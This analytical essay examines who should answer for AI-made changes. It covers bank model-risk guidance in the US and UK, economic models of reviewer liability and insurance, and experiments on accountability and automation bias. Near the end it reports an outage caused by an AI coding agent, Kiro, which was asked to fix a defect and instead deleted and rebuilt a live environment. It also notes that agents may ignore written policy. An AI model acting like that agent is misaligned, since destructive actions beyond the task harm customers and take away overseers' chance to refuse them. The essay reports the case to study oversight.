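Another footnote in the Federal Reserve's text excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers traditional statistical models and AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. Banks should use their own risk management to decide how to govern whatever the guidance leaves out.

Whether the guidance covers an AI-made change depends on what the AI system is changing. A statistical credit-scoring model is still a statistical model after an AI agent rewrites part of it, so the guidance appears to cover the altered model but not the agent. Ordinary software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it does not count as a model. Much of the code that AI systems write for banks is probably software of this kind, and neither the old guidance nor the new provides for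 an owner or a validator for it.

An article in American Banker criticised the agencies for excluding AI without saying what should replace the earlier expectation. It argued that a bank will still have to explain to examiners how it challenges its generative AI. Quartz (2026) reports that examiners have been asking banks which people or roles have the power to step in when an AI system fails. Examiners have no rulebook specific to AI and are extending existing ones to cover it.

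When the OCC issued the new guidance, it said the agencies planned to publish a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". They do not appear to have done so yet. On 13 November they extended the comment period for a different proposal, on third-party risk management guidance (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

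On 4 November, the OCC's bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduced a framework for OCC examiners to assess how banks use AI, which the administration now calls "super intelligence". In the framework, the OCC (2026) advises that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

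According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework says that a bank's board and senior management "may" identify accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI. They may also give someone the authority to approve a system at important stages of its life. The firm stresses that none of this creates an expectation or requirement for banks.

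The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework. A footnote adds that the content "has been reviewed, edited, and approved by a human", but does not name the person.

### The UK puts a senior manager above the owner

The UK's rules are stricter about naming individuals. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), a supervisory statement known as SS1/23. Since May 2024, the statement has applied to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. It defines the model owner as "the individual accountable for a model's development, implementation and use", who may also be the model's developer or user.

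Banks should record an owner for every model. The owner must make sure that the model is in the right risk tier, has had the validation required for that tier, and has its performance monitored. Validators must not help develop the model or have a stake in whether it is approved.

The statement also requires the bank to give a senior manager overall responsibility for model governance. This person should be the most senior individual responsible for the risks from the bank's models. The manager's duties may include ensuring effective challenge, independent validation and enough resources, and acting promptly when model risk exceeds the board's limits. Model owners, developers and users still have their own responsibilities.

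Senior managers are responsible for resources, which neither a QP nor a model owner can easily secure alone. A validator with twenty changes to read by Friday cannot hire a colleague, but a senior manager usually can. Putting that responsibility in writing makes it harder to blame the validator for rushing.

UK banks have less room than US banks to treat generative AI separately from other models. The Prudential Regulation Authority applies its principles to all models used in business decisions, regardless of the technology. Its definition of a model also includes methods with qualitative outputs, whereas the US definition requires numerical estimates. A language model that summarises a company's creditworthiness in prose could therefore count as a model in the UK but fall outside the US guidance.

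### The duty of responsibility

SS1/23 contains expectations rather than legal rules, and the threat of personal punishment comes from elsewhere. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator can take action against a senior manager if it shows that:

- the firm broke a regulatory requirement;
- the person was, at that time, the senior manager responsible for the activity in which the breach occurred;
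- the person did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

The second condition of this duty of responsibility depends on a statement of responsibilities that the firm prepares in advance for each senior manager. The statement sets out what the manager is in charge of, and the firm must update it when the job changes significantly. SS1/23 requires it to mention model risk explicitly, which makes it difficult for the manager to argue later that someone else was responsible for models.

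The third condition contains the reasonable-steps test, and most disputes would be about whether the manager met it. Regulators consider what the manager knew or should have known, how large and complex the business was, whether it was sensible to delegate a task to a particular person, and how well the manager supervised that person. They judge the manager by what was reasonable at the time, without hindsight. In 2013 Parliament legislated for managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but in 2016 it put the burden of proof on the regulator.

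Reasonable steps for a senior manager would include asking how many changes the validators handle, reading the reports on overdue validations and paying for more staff when the backlog grows. The manager would not be expected to read a credit model's code. Doing nothing after receiving three such reports would leave a manager in a weak position, and never asking for any might be worse, because the test includes what the manager should have known.

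Good paperwork can also help a manager meet the test, since the manager's evidence will be policies, minutes and dashboards. An investigator would have to examine a sample of the reviews to tell whether they were substantive.

Senior managers must also follow personal conduct rules, one of which requires them to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the firm complies with regulation. The PRA relied on that rule when it fined TSB's former chief information officer. A separate criminal offence, with a maximum sentence of seven years, covers senior managers whose decisions cause a bank to fail, though a single faulty credit model would very rarely do so. The prosecution must prove that the manager knew of the risk and that his or her conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected.

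### Reform, and what regulators want from managers of AI

In July 2025 the Treasury, the PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) consulted on making the regime cheaper to run, and planned the first rule changes for 2026. They proposed giving firms more time to seek approval for a replacement when a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, and letting firms submit updated statements of responsibilities periodically instead of after each significant change. The duty of responsibility would remain. With less frequent updates, investigators of a model failure might have to rely on the firm's internal records to establish who held the job at the time.

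The Treasury wanted to go further with staff below senior-manager level. Firms must currently certify each year that people in certain influential jobs are fit to do them. The Treasury proposed removing this requirement from the statute so that regulators could design a lighter version in their own rules.

The FCA's certification rules cover the job of approving the deployment of a trading algorithm or an amendment to one. This is unusually close to a sign-off on an AI-made change. However, the firm certifies that the approver is fit to approve, and the approver does not certify to the state that the algorithm is sound, as a QP does for a batch of medicine. There is no equivalent certified job for approving changes to a credit-scoring model.

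Regulators have also begun to doubt that having a human check each output is the right safeguard. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, think retaining overall accountability is more important.

This is a realistic response to the evidence on automation bias and to AI systems that produce more decisions than people can read. But it relies on the executive rather than a certifier, and its safety depends on whether the bank's monitoring would catch a fault that nobody had thought to look for.

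### One change to a credit model

Suppose a UK bank uses an AI agent to improve its credit-scoring model. The agent adds a measure of how much an applicant's income varies from month to month. In tests, the new version is slightly better at predicting who will default. It also rejects many seasonal workers who earn most of their money in summer but repay reliably.

The developer who ran the agent is accountable for testing and documenting the change as the bank's standards require. That includes explaining why income variation belongs in the model, even though the agent chose it. If the developer cannot explain why, the validator will have little to challenge beyond the test results.

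Next, someone decides whether the change is material. Under SS1/23, banks should set criteria for this in their policies, and material changes go through fuller validation and approval. Suppose the bank's criterion is a change of three percentage points in the share of applicants it accepts. The old version accepted 6,200 of 10,000 applicants and the new one accepts 6,000, a fall of two points, which is below the threshold. But acceptances among the 600 seasonal workers in the group have fallen from 360 to 160.

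On that criterion the change is immaterial, so the validator may never see it even though the owner has followed the policy. Such a threshold also lets small changes accumulate, so ten changes of one point each could transform the model without any triggering a validation. AI agents make this more likely because they make small changes easy. Full validation at fixed intervals would eventually catch the drift, which is one reason to regret that the US agencies dropped it.

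Even if the change reaches the validator, the standard tests may not be enough. The 2011 US guidance recommended running the old and new versions side by side and comparing both with actual outcomes. That works well for borrowers who received loans, but the bank never finds out whether the seasonal workers it rejected would have repaid. The validator has to notice this gap by asking how the new measure affects people with unusual incomes. The bank could also lend to a small random sample of the applicants whom the model rejects, much as medicine importers re-test random samples, and accept some losses to get the missing data.

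The approver may be an individual or a committee. SS1/23 makes the approver responsible for ensuring that the bank acts on the validator's recommendations. If the validator recommends a separate check on seasonal workers and a committee lets the model go live without it, the committee is at fault, though its members may find it easy to blame one another.

The table sets out who answers for what, and what each person could face.

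| Person | Answers for | Personal exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Testing and documenting the change | Discipline by the bank; FCA action for a breach of the conduct rules |
| Model owner | The right risk tier, validation and monitoring | The same as the developer |
| Validator | An objective opinion on whether the model is sound | The same as the developer |
| Approver | Acting on the validator's recommendations | The same as the developer, for each committee member's own conduct |
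| Senior manager | The governance of all the bank's models, including resources | The conduct rules, plus a fine or ban under the duty of responsibility |

The FCA's conduct rules apply to almost everyone at a bank except staff in ancillary jobs such as catering. They require integrity and "due skill, care and diligence". A breach requires personal fault, so an honest mistake in reasonably careful work is not a breach. An owner who split one large change into several small ones to avoid validation would risk a breach, but a validator who overlooked the seasonal workers after a careful review probably would not.

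The senior manager can face a penalty under the duty of responsibility only if the bank itself has broken a rule. Turning away good customers might be bad business but break no rule. If the rejections did break the FCA's consumer protection rules, investigators could ask what the senior manager had done to prevent it. The manager may have a good answer if the validators had enough staff and the policy looked sensible when the bank adopted it. All five people could therefore miss a serious error without any of them being liable to a penalty.

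### Compared with the QP's certificate

One Qualified Person (QP) signs for the whole release, while a bank divides that responsibility among people with different interests and, at least in the UK, puts an executive over all of them.

For reviewing AI-made changes, the bank validator's role is a more useful guide than the QP's. A QP checks a batch against an approved recipe, whereas a validator judges whether the model itself is sound, as a reviewer of new code usually must do with the code. The bank also separates the person who wants the change from the person who judges it, which the EU directive does not require of a medicine factory.

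QP certification is harder to avoid than full review of a bank model, because every batch needs a certificate, even one that looks identical to earlier batches. A change to a bank's model gets full review only if someone classifies it as material, and the first person to make that judgement may be the one who wants the change to go live. A software team could copy the bank's division of labour and still lose most of the benefit by letting authors decide which of their own changes count as minor.

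The two regimes also differ in how long responsibility lasts. A QP certifies a finished batch once, whereas a model owner remains accountable after release. Continuing accountability suits software better, because a credit model can become less accurate when the economy changes, even if nobody alters it.

The bank's arrangement puts the most personal risk on the executive, who is unlikely to have read the change, and much less on the validator, whose job is to find its faults. Fining validators who pass a bad model could reverse this, but it would also give them a stake in the outcome, and the rules depend on their having none. A validator who could be fined for approving a faulty change, but never for rejecting a sound one, would have a strong personal interest in rejecting changes.

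## Theory: how personal liability changes what a reviewer does

A validator who could be fined for approving a faulty change can lower that risk by reading more carefully or by approving fewer changes. In a simple model, the choice depends more on the workload than on the size of the fine.

### How long to read

Suppose that a change contains a fault and a reviewer spends *t* hours looking for it. The chance of finding it is

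1 − exp(−*t*/*τ*)

where *τ* (tau) measures how hard the change is to check. The reviewer has a 63% chance of finding the fault after *τ* hours and an 86% chance after twice as long, so each further hour adds less. *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* sets up the problem in much the same way. It assumes that an inspector searches at random, and looks for the speed that best balances the cost of time against the cost of errors. Programmers don't read code at random, but they too probably find the obvious faults early and the subtle ones late, if at all.

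Let *q* be the chance that a change is faulty, *d* the chance that somebody traces a missed fault to the reviewer and penalises them, and *L* the size of that penalty. (In the earlier formula for refusal rates, *d* stood for something else, the share of faulty changes that a reviewer stops.) If an hour of the reviewer's time is worth *w*, reviewing one change costs them

*w* × *t* + *q* × *d* × *L* × exp(−*t*/*τ*)

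The first term is the time spent and the second is the expected penalty for a fault that slips through. It pays to keep reading as long as another minute reduces the second term by more than it adds to the first. The two effects balance when *w* = (*qdL*/*τ*) × exp(−*t*/*τ*), which gives the reviewer's best reading time:

*t*\* = *τ* × ln(*qdL* / (*wτ*))

If *qdL* is smaller than *wτ*, the formula gives a negative number, and the reviewer does best by not reading at all.

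Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of changes are faulty, a missed fault has a 10% chance of leading to a penalty, and the penalty is $200,000. Suppose also that *τ* is one hour and the reviewer's time is worth $100 an hour. Signing a change unread then carries an expected penalty of $400. The best reading time is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39 hours, in which the reviewer finds 75% of the faults.

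Reading time grows with the logarithm of the penalty, so large increases in the penalty produce modest increases in care. Doubling the penalty from $200,000 to $400,000 adds about 42 minutes of reading. At $50,000 or less, the reviewer has no financial reason to read anything.

We have also assumed that the reviewer could find any fault, given enough time. Suppose instead that they can't find half the faults however long they read, perhaps because they don't understand the method that the AI system used. Reading is then worth less to them, so they stop after 0.69 hours and find 25% of all faults instead of 75%. A heavier penalty would make them read longer, but they could never find more than 50%.

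### Fifty changes a day

A reviewer who spends 1.39 hours on each change can finish five in an eight-hour day. If fifty arrive and the reviewer has to sign them all, each gets 0.16 hours, or just under ten minutes, and the reviewer finds about 15% of the faults. The penalty no longer affects the time spent on each change, because the reviewer is already using every available hour.

| Invented case | Hours per change | Faults found |
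|---|---|---|
| No time limit, $50,000 penalty | 0 | 0% |
| No time limit, $200,000 penalty | 1.39 | 75% |
| No time limit, $400,000 penalty | 2.08 | 88% |
| Fifty changes a day, $200,000 penalty | 0.16 | 15% |
| Fifty changes a day, $400,000 penalty | 0.16 | 15% |
| Fifty changes a day, changes twice as easy to check | 0.16 | 27% |

The last row shows that if better explanations or tools halved *τ*, the reviewer would find almost twice as many faults in the same ten minutes. The employer could also hire more people, but reading fifty changes properly would take about 69 hours a day, or nearly nine reviewers.

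A signatory who can hold changes back would pass about five of the fifty, because that is how many there is time to read properly. This signatory releases less than a thirtieth as many faults as someone who skims all fifty. But they also find only half as many, so an employer who judged reviewers by the number of faults they caught would prefer the skimmer.

Whether signatories hold changes back depends on what they lose by refusing, such as part of a bonus or a manager's goodwill. With these numbers, passing a change after a proper reading costs the signatory $239, made up of $139 of time and $100 of remaining expected penalty. If refusing a change loses them less than that, they do best by refusing everything. As the loss rises above $239, they sign more changes and read each one less. At about $395 they sign all fifty. At that point, one more signature adds $341 in expected penalties for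 that change and another $54 by taking time away from the other changes.

Doubling the penalty doubles the $395. A heavier penalty can therefore still change what an overloaded signatory does, but only by making them refuse to sign some of the fifty. If each refusal costs $500, for example, the signatory signs all fifty under the original penalty, after less than ten minutes on each. Under the doubled penalty, they sign only about six and refuse the rest without reading them, which gives them time to read those six far better, at 1.3 hours each.

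A reviewer can also resign. Anyone signing all fifty changes would face an expected penalty of about $17,000 a day, which no ordinary salary would cover, so people who do sign at that rate must believe the risk is far smaller. If they put the chance of a penalty at one in a thousand, the expected cost falls to about $200 a day, which a salary might well cover. But that is only $4 a change, far too little to make reading each one worthwhile, so they sign without looking.

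Personal liability can improve the review of every change while the reviewer has time to spare. Once that time runs out, it can improve the review of some changes only if the reviewer refuses others. A reviewer who can't risk refusing will resign or sign without reviewing properly.

### Losses beyond what a person can pay

The harm from a bad release can far exceed a reviewer's assets. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) shows that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one, since they can lose no more than they have. Under strict liability, where people pay for any harm they cause, people with fewer assets therefore take less care, and those with too little to lose take none.

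Suppose that, in the example, a missed fault costs customers $2 million and the $200,000 penalty is all the reviewer has. The best reading time, counting customers' losses, would be about six hours, but the reviewer stops after 1.39 hours. Their expected penalty is a hundredth of the expected harm, because they can pay only a tenth of the loss and are penalised for only a tenth of the faults they miss. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, distinguishes between defendants who cannot pay and those who never come to court. A larger fine can make up for a low chance of being caught, but not for the reviewer's inability to pay.

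Shavell found the problem less serious under a negligence rule, where people pay only if they took less than due care. Taking due care then removes the liability completely, while under strict liability it only makes liability less likely. Suppose the reviewer owns $100,000 and due care means 1.39 hours of reading. Under strict liability they would read for only 0.69 hours, at a total expected cost of $169. Under negligence, reading for 1.39 hours costs $139 and leaves no liability, so they comply. They would comply even with assets as low as about $74,000.

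The Qualified Person and the UK senior manager both face standards closer to negligence than to strict liability. This makes limited personal wealth less of an obstacle to deterrence than it would be under strict liability, but someone must be able to tell afterwards whether the reviewer met the standard.

Shavell's other remedies include making an employer or parent company liable as well, regulating safety directly, and imposing criminal penalties, which can deter people who have too little money for liability to deter them. He warned that criminal penalties are costly for society to impose. Like a criminal penalty, losing a licence can hurt someone with no savings, because it takes away future earnings.

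Regulators could also punish careless signing before it causes harm. If auditors examined a random 2% of approved changes and fined a reviewer $20,000 for each one signed unread, the expected penalty for signing a change unread would be $400. The $200,000 penalty in the first example gives the same expected penalty, but most professionals could pay a $20,000 fine. The auditors would need some way to tell whether the reviewer had read a change, such as asking the reviewer to explain it.

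### Insurance and indemnity

Insurance moves the loss to someone who can pay it, but may also remove the reason to take care. In Shavell's model, a fully insured person takes the right amount of care if the insurer can observe how careful they are and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer can't, compulsory full cover leads people to take no care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, again found that compulsory cover improves incentives when insurers can observe care and weakens them when they can't.

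Insurers can easily check whether a company has installed a testing tool, but not whether a reviewer thought about what was on the screen, so they are likely to base premiums on logs, certificates and training records. With the invented numbers, a reviewer whose policy required them to pay the first $50,000 of a loss would have no reason to read the change.

An employer's promise to cover the penalty has the same effect as insurance, without the premium. But the employer can observe more than an insurer can, and can dismiss a careless reviewer. Contracts can also shift liability between companies. Medical Economics (2025) reports that hospitals' agreements with AI vendors may do this long before a case reaches court.

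Leaving signatories to pay a substantial part of any loss seems more workable than banning insurance and indemnities for them. Shavell notes that the Soviet Union barred liability insurance, apparently to keep people careful, and that some Western countries once prevented its sale. In his model, a ban usually makes people more careful, but it also makes cautious people give up the activity. A ban for signatories would therefore mean fewer candidates, and those who remained might be the people least worried about a penalty.

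### The file and the code

An investigator can always read the written record of a review but will rarely know how hard the reviewer concentrated, so the reviewer has a reason to spend time on the record instead of the code.

In the model in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), a worker puts effort into two tasks only if another hour on either brings the same reward. If an employer can measure and reward only one of them, the worker abandons the other. The paper's main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

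The economists also considered a client who can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail. If attention to detail is essential, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality. They assumed that people like work enough to do a certain amount without extra pay, and that a worker on a fixed wage will divide this effort as the employer asks.

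Paperwork can have the same effect on review. Suppose a better file also reduces the reviewer's chance of a penalty, and half an hour of writing protects them as much as an hour of reading. With the model's invented numbers, the reviewer writes for just over an hour, never opens the code and finds no faults. Real reviewers are seldom so cynical, but judging them by their records will push them towards writing instead of reading. The model gives some reason to think a salaried reviewer who enjoys finding faults may read more code than one who fears a penalty.

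One remedy is to require a document that is hard to write without reading the material under review, such as an account in the reviewer's own words of what could go wrong. This worked better before language models could write a convincing account in seconds. A reviewer who hasn't read the material will find it harder to answer questions in person or to find faults planted as a test.

An employer can also redesign the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer with two workers should give the easily measured tasks to one and the rest to the other. One person could keep the records, with strict targets, while another reads the code on a fixed salary. Where performance is hard to measure, employers can limit other work instead of offering rewards, so they might forbid reviewers to do anything else during review hours.

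The same paper supports naming one person. Under its assumptions, making a single worker responsible for each task is best, and the two economists believed they were the first to derive this principle formally. The result gives little guidance on how severe the penalty should be.

### When no is the safer answer

Most of the changes a cautious signatory refuses are sound. In the fifty-change example, a signatory who approves five changes holds back forty-five, about forty-four of them sound. Customers lose the benefit of those sound changes, one of which might have been an urgent security fix.

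*AI on Call* (Dai and Singh, 2021) argues that prescribing the standard treatment makes a doctor essentially immune from liability, so some doctors may "play it safe" instead of prescribing what would suit the patient best.

If an employer responds by penalising unjustified refusals as well, every doubtful refusal becomes riskier for the signatory, who past a certain point approves everything. A negligence standard is safer. Under it, someone who has read a change for the required 1.39 hours faces no penalty, so signing costs them $139 instead of $239 and they have less reason to refuse. Letting reviewers hand a doubtful change to a colleague without losing anything also helps.

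### When disagreeing with the AI is riskier

A reviewer may also defer to an AI system because disagreeing with it looks worse afterwards. Suppose the AI recommends a change and the reviewer thinks it wrong with probability *p*. Harm follows if the reviewer accepts wrong advice or rejects right advice. Let the chance of a penalty be *a* for harm after accepting and *r* for harm after rejecting. If the penalty is the same size in both cases, rejecting is the safer choice only when

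*p* > *r* / (*a* + *r*)

If a reviewer is as likely to be held liable for wrongly rejecting advice as for wrongly accepting it, the reviewer rejects whatever is more likely wrong than right. If the chance is instead 30% for a wrong rejection and 10% for a wrong acceptance, the reviewer should accept the advice unless at least 75% sure that it is wrong, so a reviewer who is 70% sure it is wrong will still sign.

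According to HealthExec, an analysis in the medical journal JAMA by Nicholson Price and colleagues found that doctors are at greater risk of a lawsuit if they reject an AI recommendation of standard care and the patient comes to harm. They also run a risk if they follow an AI recommendation of non-standard treatment. Following the accepted standard protects doctors whether or not the AI recommends it. Price and colleagues expected courts to accept reliance on AI as a defence well before they punish doctors for ignoring it. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Medical Economics (2025) that for now doctors are safest using AI to confirm their own judgement, but that jurors may come to see following its advice as reasonable.

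Software has no professional standard of care as settled as medicine's. If a company normally releases whatever passes the tests and an AI reviewer's check, a person who refuses departs from normal practice. The company, or a regulator, could counter this by declaring in advance that the signatory can't use the AI's approval as a defence. Accepting and rejecting would then carry similar risks. The signatory would still need to know enough to judge the change, because someone who can't may as well follow the AI.

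### The fairness objection

All of this concerns whether liability works. Many people also think it unjust to punish a reviewer for a fault in work that nobody fully understands. Their argument has three premises:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had control over it and knew, or could have found out, that it was likely.
2. Someone who reviews opaque AI work may have neither the control nor the knowledge.
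3. Other people did have some control, including those who built the system, chose to use it and decided how fast the work should go.

A penalty for the reviewer therefore makes one person take blame that belongs to others, as in the "moral crumple zone" mentioned earlier. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the moral kind protects the technology's reputation at the expense of "the nearest human operator".

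One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system, when there was too little. The control room had no direct indicator of the relevant water level, and managers had known for weeks about problems with the filters that set off the accident. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

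Before Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, the autopilot disengaged and left control to pilots who had little practice flying without it. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could officially have failed.

Elish also gives a counterexample, in which blame did not fall on the operator. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six accidents in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and months of inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer when the story became public. Her article is about public blame rather than legal liability, although she argues that public blame can influence official inquiries.

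The first premise is widely accepted for punishment but not for compensation, since under strict liability people must pay damages even when they are not at fault. The premise therefore supports a stronger case against fines and prison than against damages.

Whether the second premise holds depends on the work. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, lawyer Nanda Min Htin describes a hospital that buys an AI tool because it detects tumours that doctors can't see, so asking a doctor to verify its findings by eye makes no sense. Htin writes that a regulator who requires a task humans cannot reliably perform is in effect "mandating a breach of duty". A competent programmer, however, can read every line of AI-made code. Code reviewers usually lack time or an explanation of the code, and an employer can help with both.

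### Does the power to refuse answer it?

Defenders of personal liability have the strong reply that a signatory always has control, because he or she may refuse to sign. Operators at Three Mile Island had to act within minutes on misleading instruments, whereas a change is not released until somebody approves it. The signatory also doesn't need to know what is wrong with the change. Not understanding it is reason enough to refuse, and signatories can hardly fail to know when they have not understood something. The 18 surgeons whom Gerke's team interviewed seem to accept something similar. According to Medical Economics, they generally agreed that final responsibility remains theirs when they use AI.

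The reply works only if the reviewer can actually refuse. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, ask for information, time and the authority to say no, which are much the same things that substantive review requires. They add that the system itself must enforce a refusal, because an AI agent may ignore an instruction in a policy document.

Nobody had the time or authority to stop the change that caused an outage at Amazon in December 2025. An engineer's AI coding tool, Kiro, was supposed to fix a defect in a service that shows customers their costs. It deleted and rebuilt the live environment instead, and customers in mainland China lost the service for 13 hours. Amazon required two people to approve changes, but it had written that rule for human engineers and not extended it to the agent. It blamed "user error" because the engineer's permissions were too broad. Granting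 those permissions may have been careless, but Amazon's explanation is no reason to blame anyone for approving the deletion, because nobody had the chance to refuse it.

A signatory may also have the right to refuse but lose too much money by using it. With the earlier numbers, a signatory who loses $400 for every change held back does better to sign all fifty. And if a manager can get a more obliging colleague to sign instead, refusing protects the person who refuses but not the customers, because the release can still go ahead.

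Even where the reply succeeds, it justifies less than its defenders usually want. The signatory controlled the decision to sign without understanding the change, so it is fair to punish that decision whether or not the change turned out to be faulty. It is much harder to justify punishing someone who read the change properly and missed a fault that most competent reviewers would have missed.

### The person or the company

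A reviewer decides how long to spend on each change, but the company decides how many changes there are and how many people review them. Liability for the company therefore affects workload and staffing, which a reviewer cannot control even when personally liable.

In the fifty-change example, if faults cost customers $2 million and the company has to pay for one missed fault in ten, its expected bill with one reviewer is about $170,000 a day. Eight more reviewers would cost $6,400 in wages and reduce the bill to about $47,000. Fining the first reviewer would reduce it by much less.

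In *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, Petrin (2026) argues for moving further towards company liability. In Canada and the UK, a company is usually liable only if the law can attribute an individual's wrongdoing to it. As AI systems do more of the work, harm may occur without any individual having done wrong, and the claim against the company then fails. Petrin would ask instead whether the enterprise as a whole met an objective standard of care. Some US courts already combine the actions or knowledge of several employees when deciding whether a company is at fault. Under Petrin's proposal, managers would be responsible for maintaining sound systems and controls, and much less for their own part in particular decisions.

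Htin reaches a similar result while keeping the ordinary law of negligence. He would require companies that use AI to design the work so that people can do it, and to train those people for the system's failures. Developers would have to show that people can oversee their systems, because building in explanations once is cheaper than having every customer's reviewers work without explanations. In the model's terms, the developer is best placed to reduce *τ*.

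There are still reasons to keep some personal liability. A company may also be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Shavell's example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions in damage. A manager who has collected a bonus for fast releases may also have left before the company pays for the harm those releases caused. And in countries where a company is liable only if a person did something wrong, a named signatory's failure to read what they signed can count as that wrong, so naming a person may make it easier to hold the company liable as well.

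Courts, too, still uphold personal responsibility. Petrin reports a 2026 case in the Federal Court of Australia, *ASIC v Bekier*, which may be the first in which a court comments directly on company directors' use of AI. The judge did not object to AI tools that help directors with their board papers, but warned against reading AI summaries instead of the papers. He held that directors "cannot rely upon an inability to cope with the volume of information".

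Applied to code review, that would rule out an overloaded signatory's most natural excuse, that there was too much to read. But the court also considered that a board can control how much information it receives. A reviewer with fifty changes to sign by the evening usually can't, and so has a much stronger claim to that excuse than the person who set the number.

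## Controlled experiments on accountability and automated advice

Psychologists who study accountability usually tell some participants that they will have to explain their decisions to somebody afterwards, tell the rest that nobody will ask, and compare how well the two groups do. This is milder than the threat of a $200,000 fine or the loss of a licence, which experimenters cannot use on volunteers.

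### When having to explain oneself helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research on accountability in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that it can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. Accountability makes people think harder and more self-critically mainly when, before forming an opinion, they learn that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they do not know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask for an explanation.

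Tetlock's *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983) tested whether it matters when people learn that they will have to justify a judgment. Participants read the evidence in a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who read the incriminating evidence first were more likely to think the defendant guilty than those who read it last. The order made no difference to participants who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict, but it still affected those who were told only afterwards.

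The QP regime assigns accountability at the right time, because a QP knows before opening a batch file that their name will be on the certificate. A company that looks for a responsible reviewer only after a failure assigns it too late. Accountability may also have to last. Research described by Notre Dame's Mendoza School of Business found that people tend to reverse decisions they made under high accountability once the pressure drops. For example, a manager who avoided favouring a friend while others were watching may favour that friend once they stop.

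The condition about the audience is harder to meet at work. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that people can usually guess the views of managers and voters. A reviewer whose manager wants the release out by Friday knows that the manager would prefer approval. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, simulated a meeting about advertising copy with staff from several agencies. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could instead lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to.

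Accountability can lead even well-meaning people to focus on the wrong details. In *Accountability* (1989), Tetlock and Boettger asked people to make predictions from a useful fact mixed with irrelevant ones. Accountable participants gave the irrelevant facts more weight than other participants did. Similarly, a nervous code reviewer might delay a change because of a variable name.

### Answering for the process or the outcome

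People under process accountability must justify how they reached a decision, while people under outcome accountability are judged only on the result. The UK senior manager's reasonable-steps test is close to process accountability, and strict liability is pure outcome accountability.

Process accountability does better than outcome accountability in most experiments that compare them. In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996), Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found that people who answered for their procedure used more of the available information. Accountability for outcomes did not have this effect and, if anything, made judgements noisier. In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Simonson and Staw had participants choose a product to invest in, told them it had done badly, and asked them to invest again. Participants put less additional money into the failing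 product if they expected to be evaluated on their decision process rather than on its results. A reviewer who has already approved the first half of a large change is in a similar position when the second half looks doubtful.

These results fit poorly with the economic model of a reviewer, in which a penalty for missed faults is enough to make the reviewer read more. The model assumes that the reviewer knows how to check better when worried, but a reviewer who does not may only worry, or defend earlier choices.

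The advantage of process accountability depends on the task, however. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments in which people judged cases from several clues. Process accountability improved judgements when each clue contributed separately to the answer, but gave no such advantage when the meaning of one clue depended on another. Many serious software faults involve a similar dependence, because two pieces of code can each be correct and fail only in combination. Reviewers who must justify their method may therefore catch a missing security check more reliably than an unexpected interaction.

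### Students and pilots with automated aids

The students in Skitka's simulated flight task missed events that their automated aid failed to announce, even though they underestimated how reliable it was. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Correcting that belief would probably not have helped them catch the missed events, but giving them a stronger reason to look at the gauges might have.

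Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), again with students and a simulated flight task. They made some participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and others for a narrower part of the job, such as responding quickly or keeping the aircraft on target. Participants accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for speed or tracking did not have this benefit. By the same logic, a reviewer who is named on every review is still accountable for the wrong thing if their manager counts completed reviews.

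Results for professionals were less encouraging. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 25 airline pilots flew simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. Accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect on performance. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors. An earlier conference abstract, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), describes the same link between felt accountability and checking in both students and pilots.

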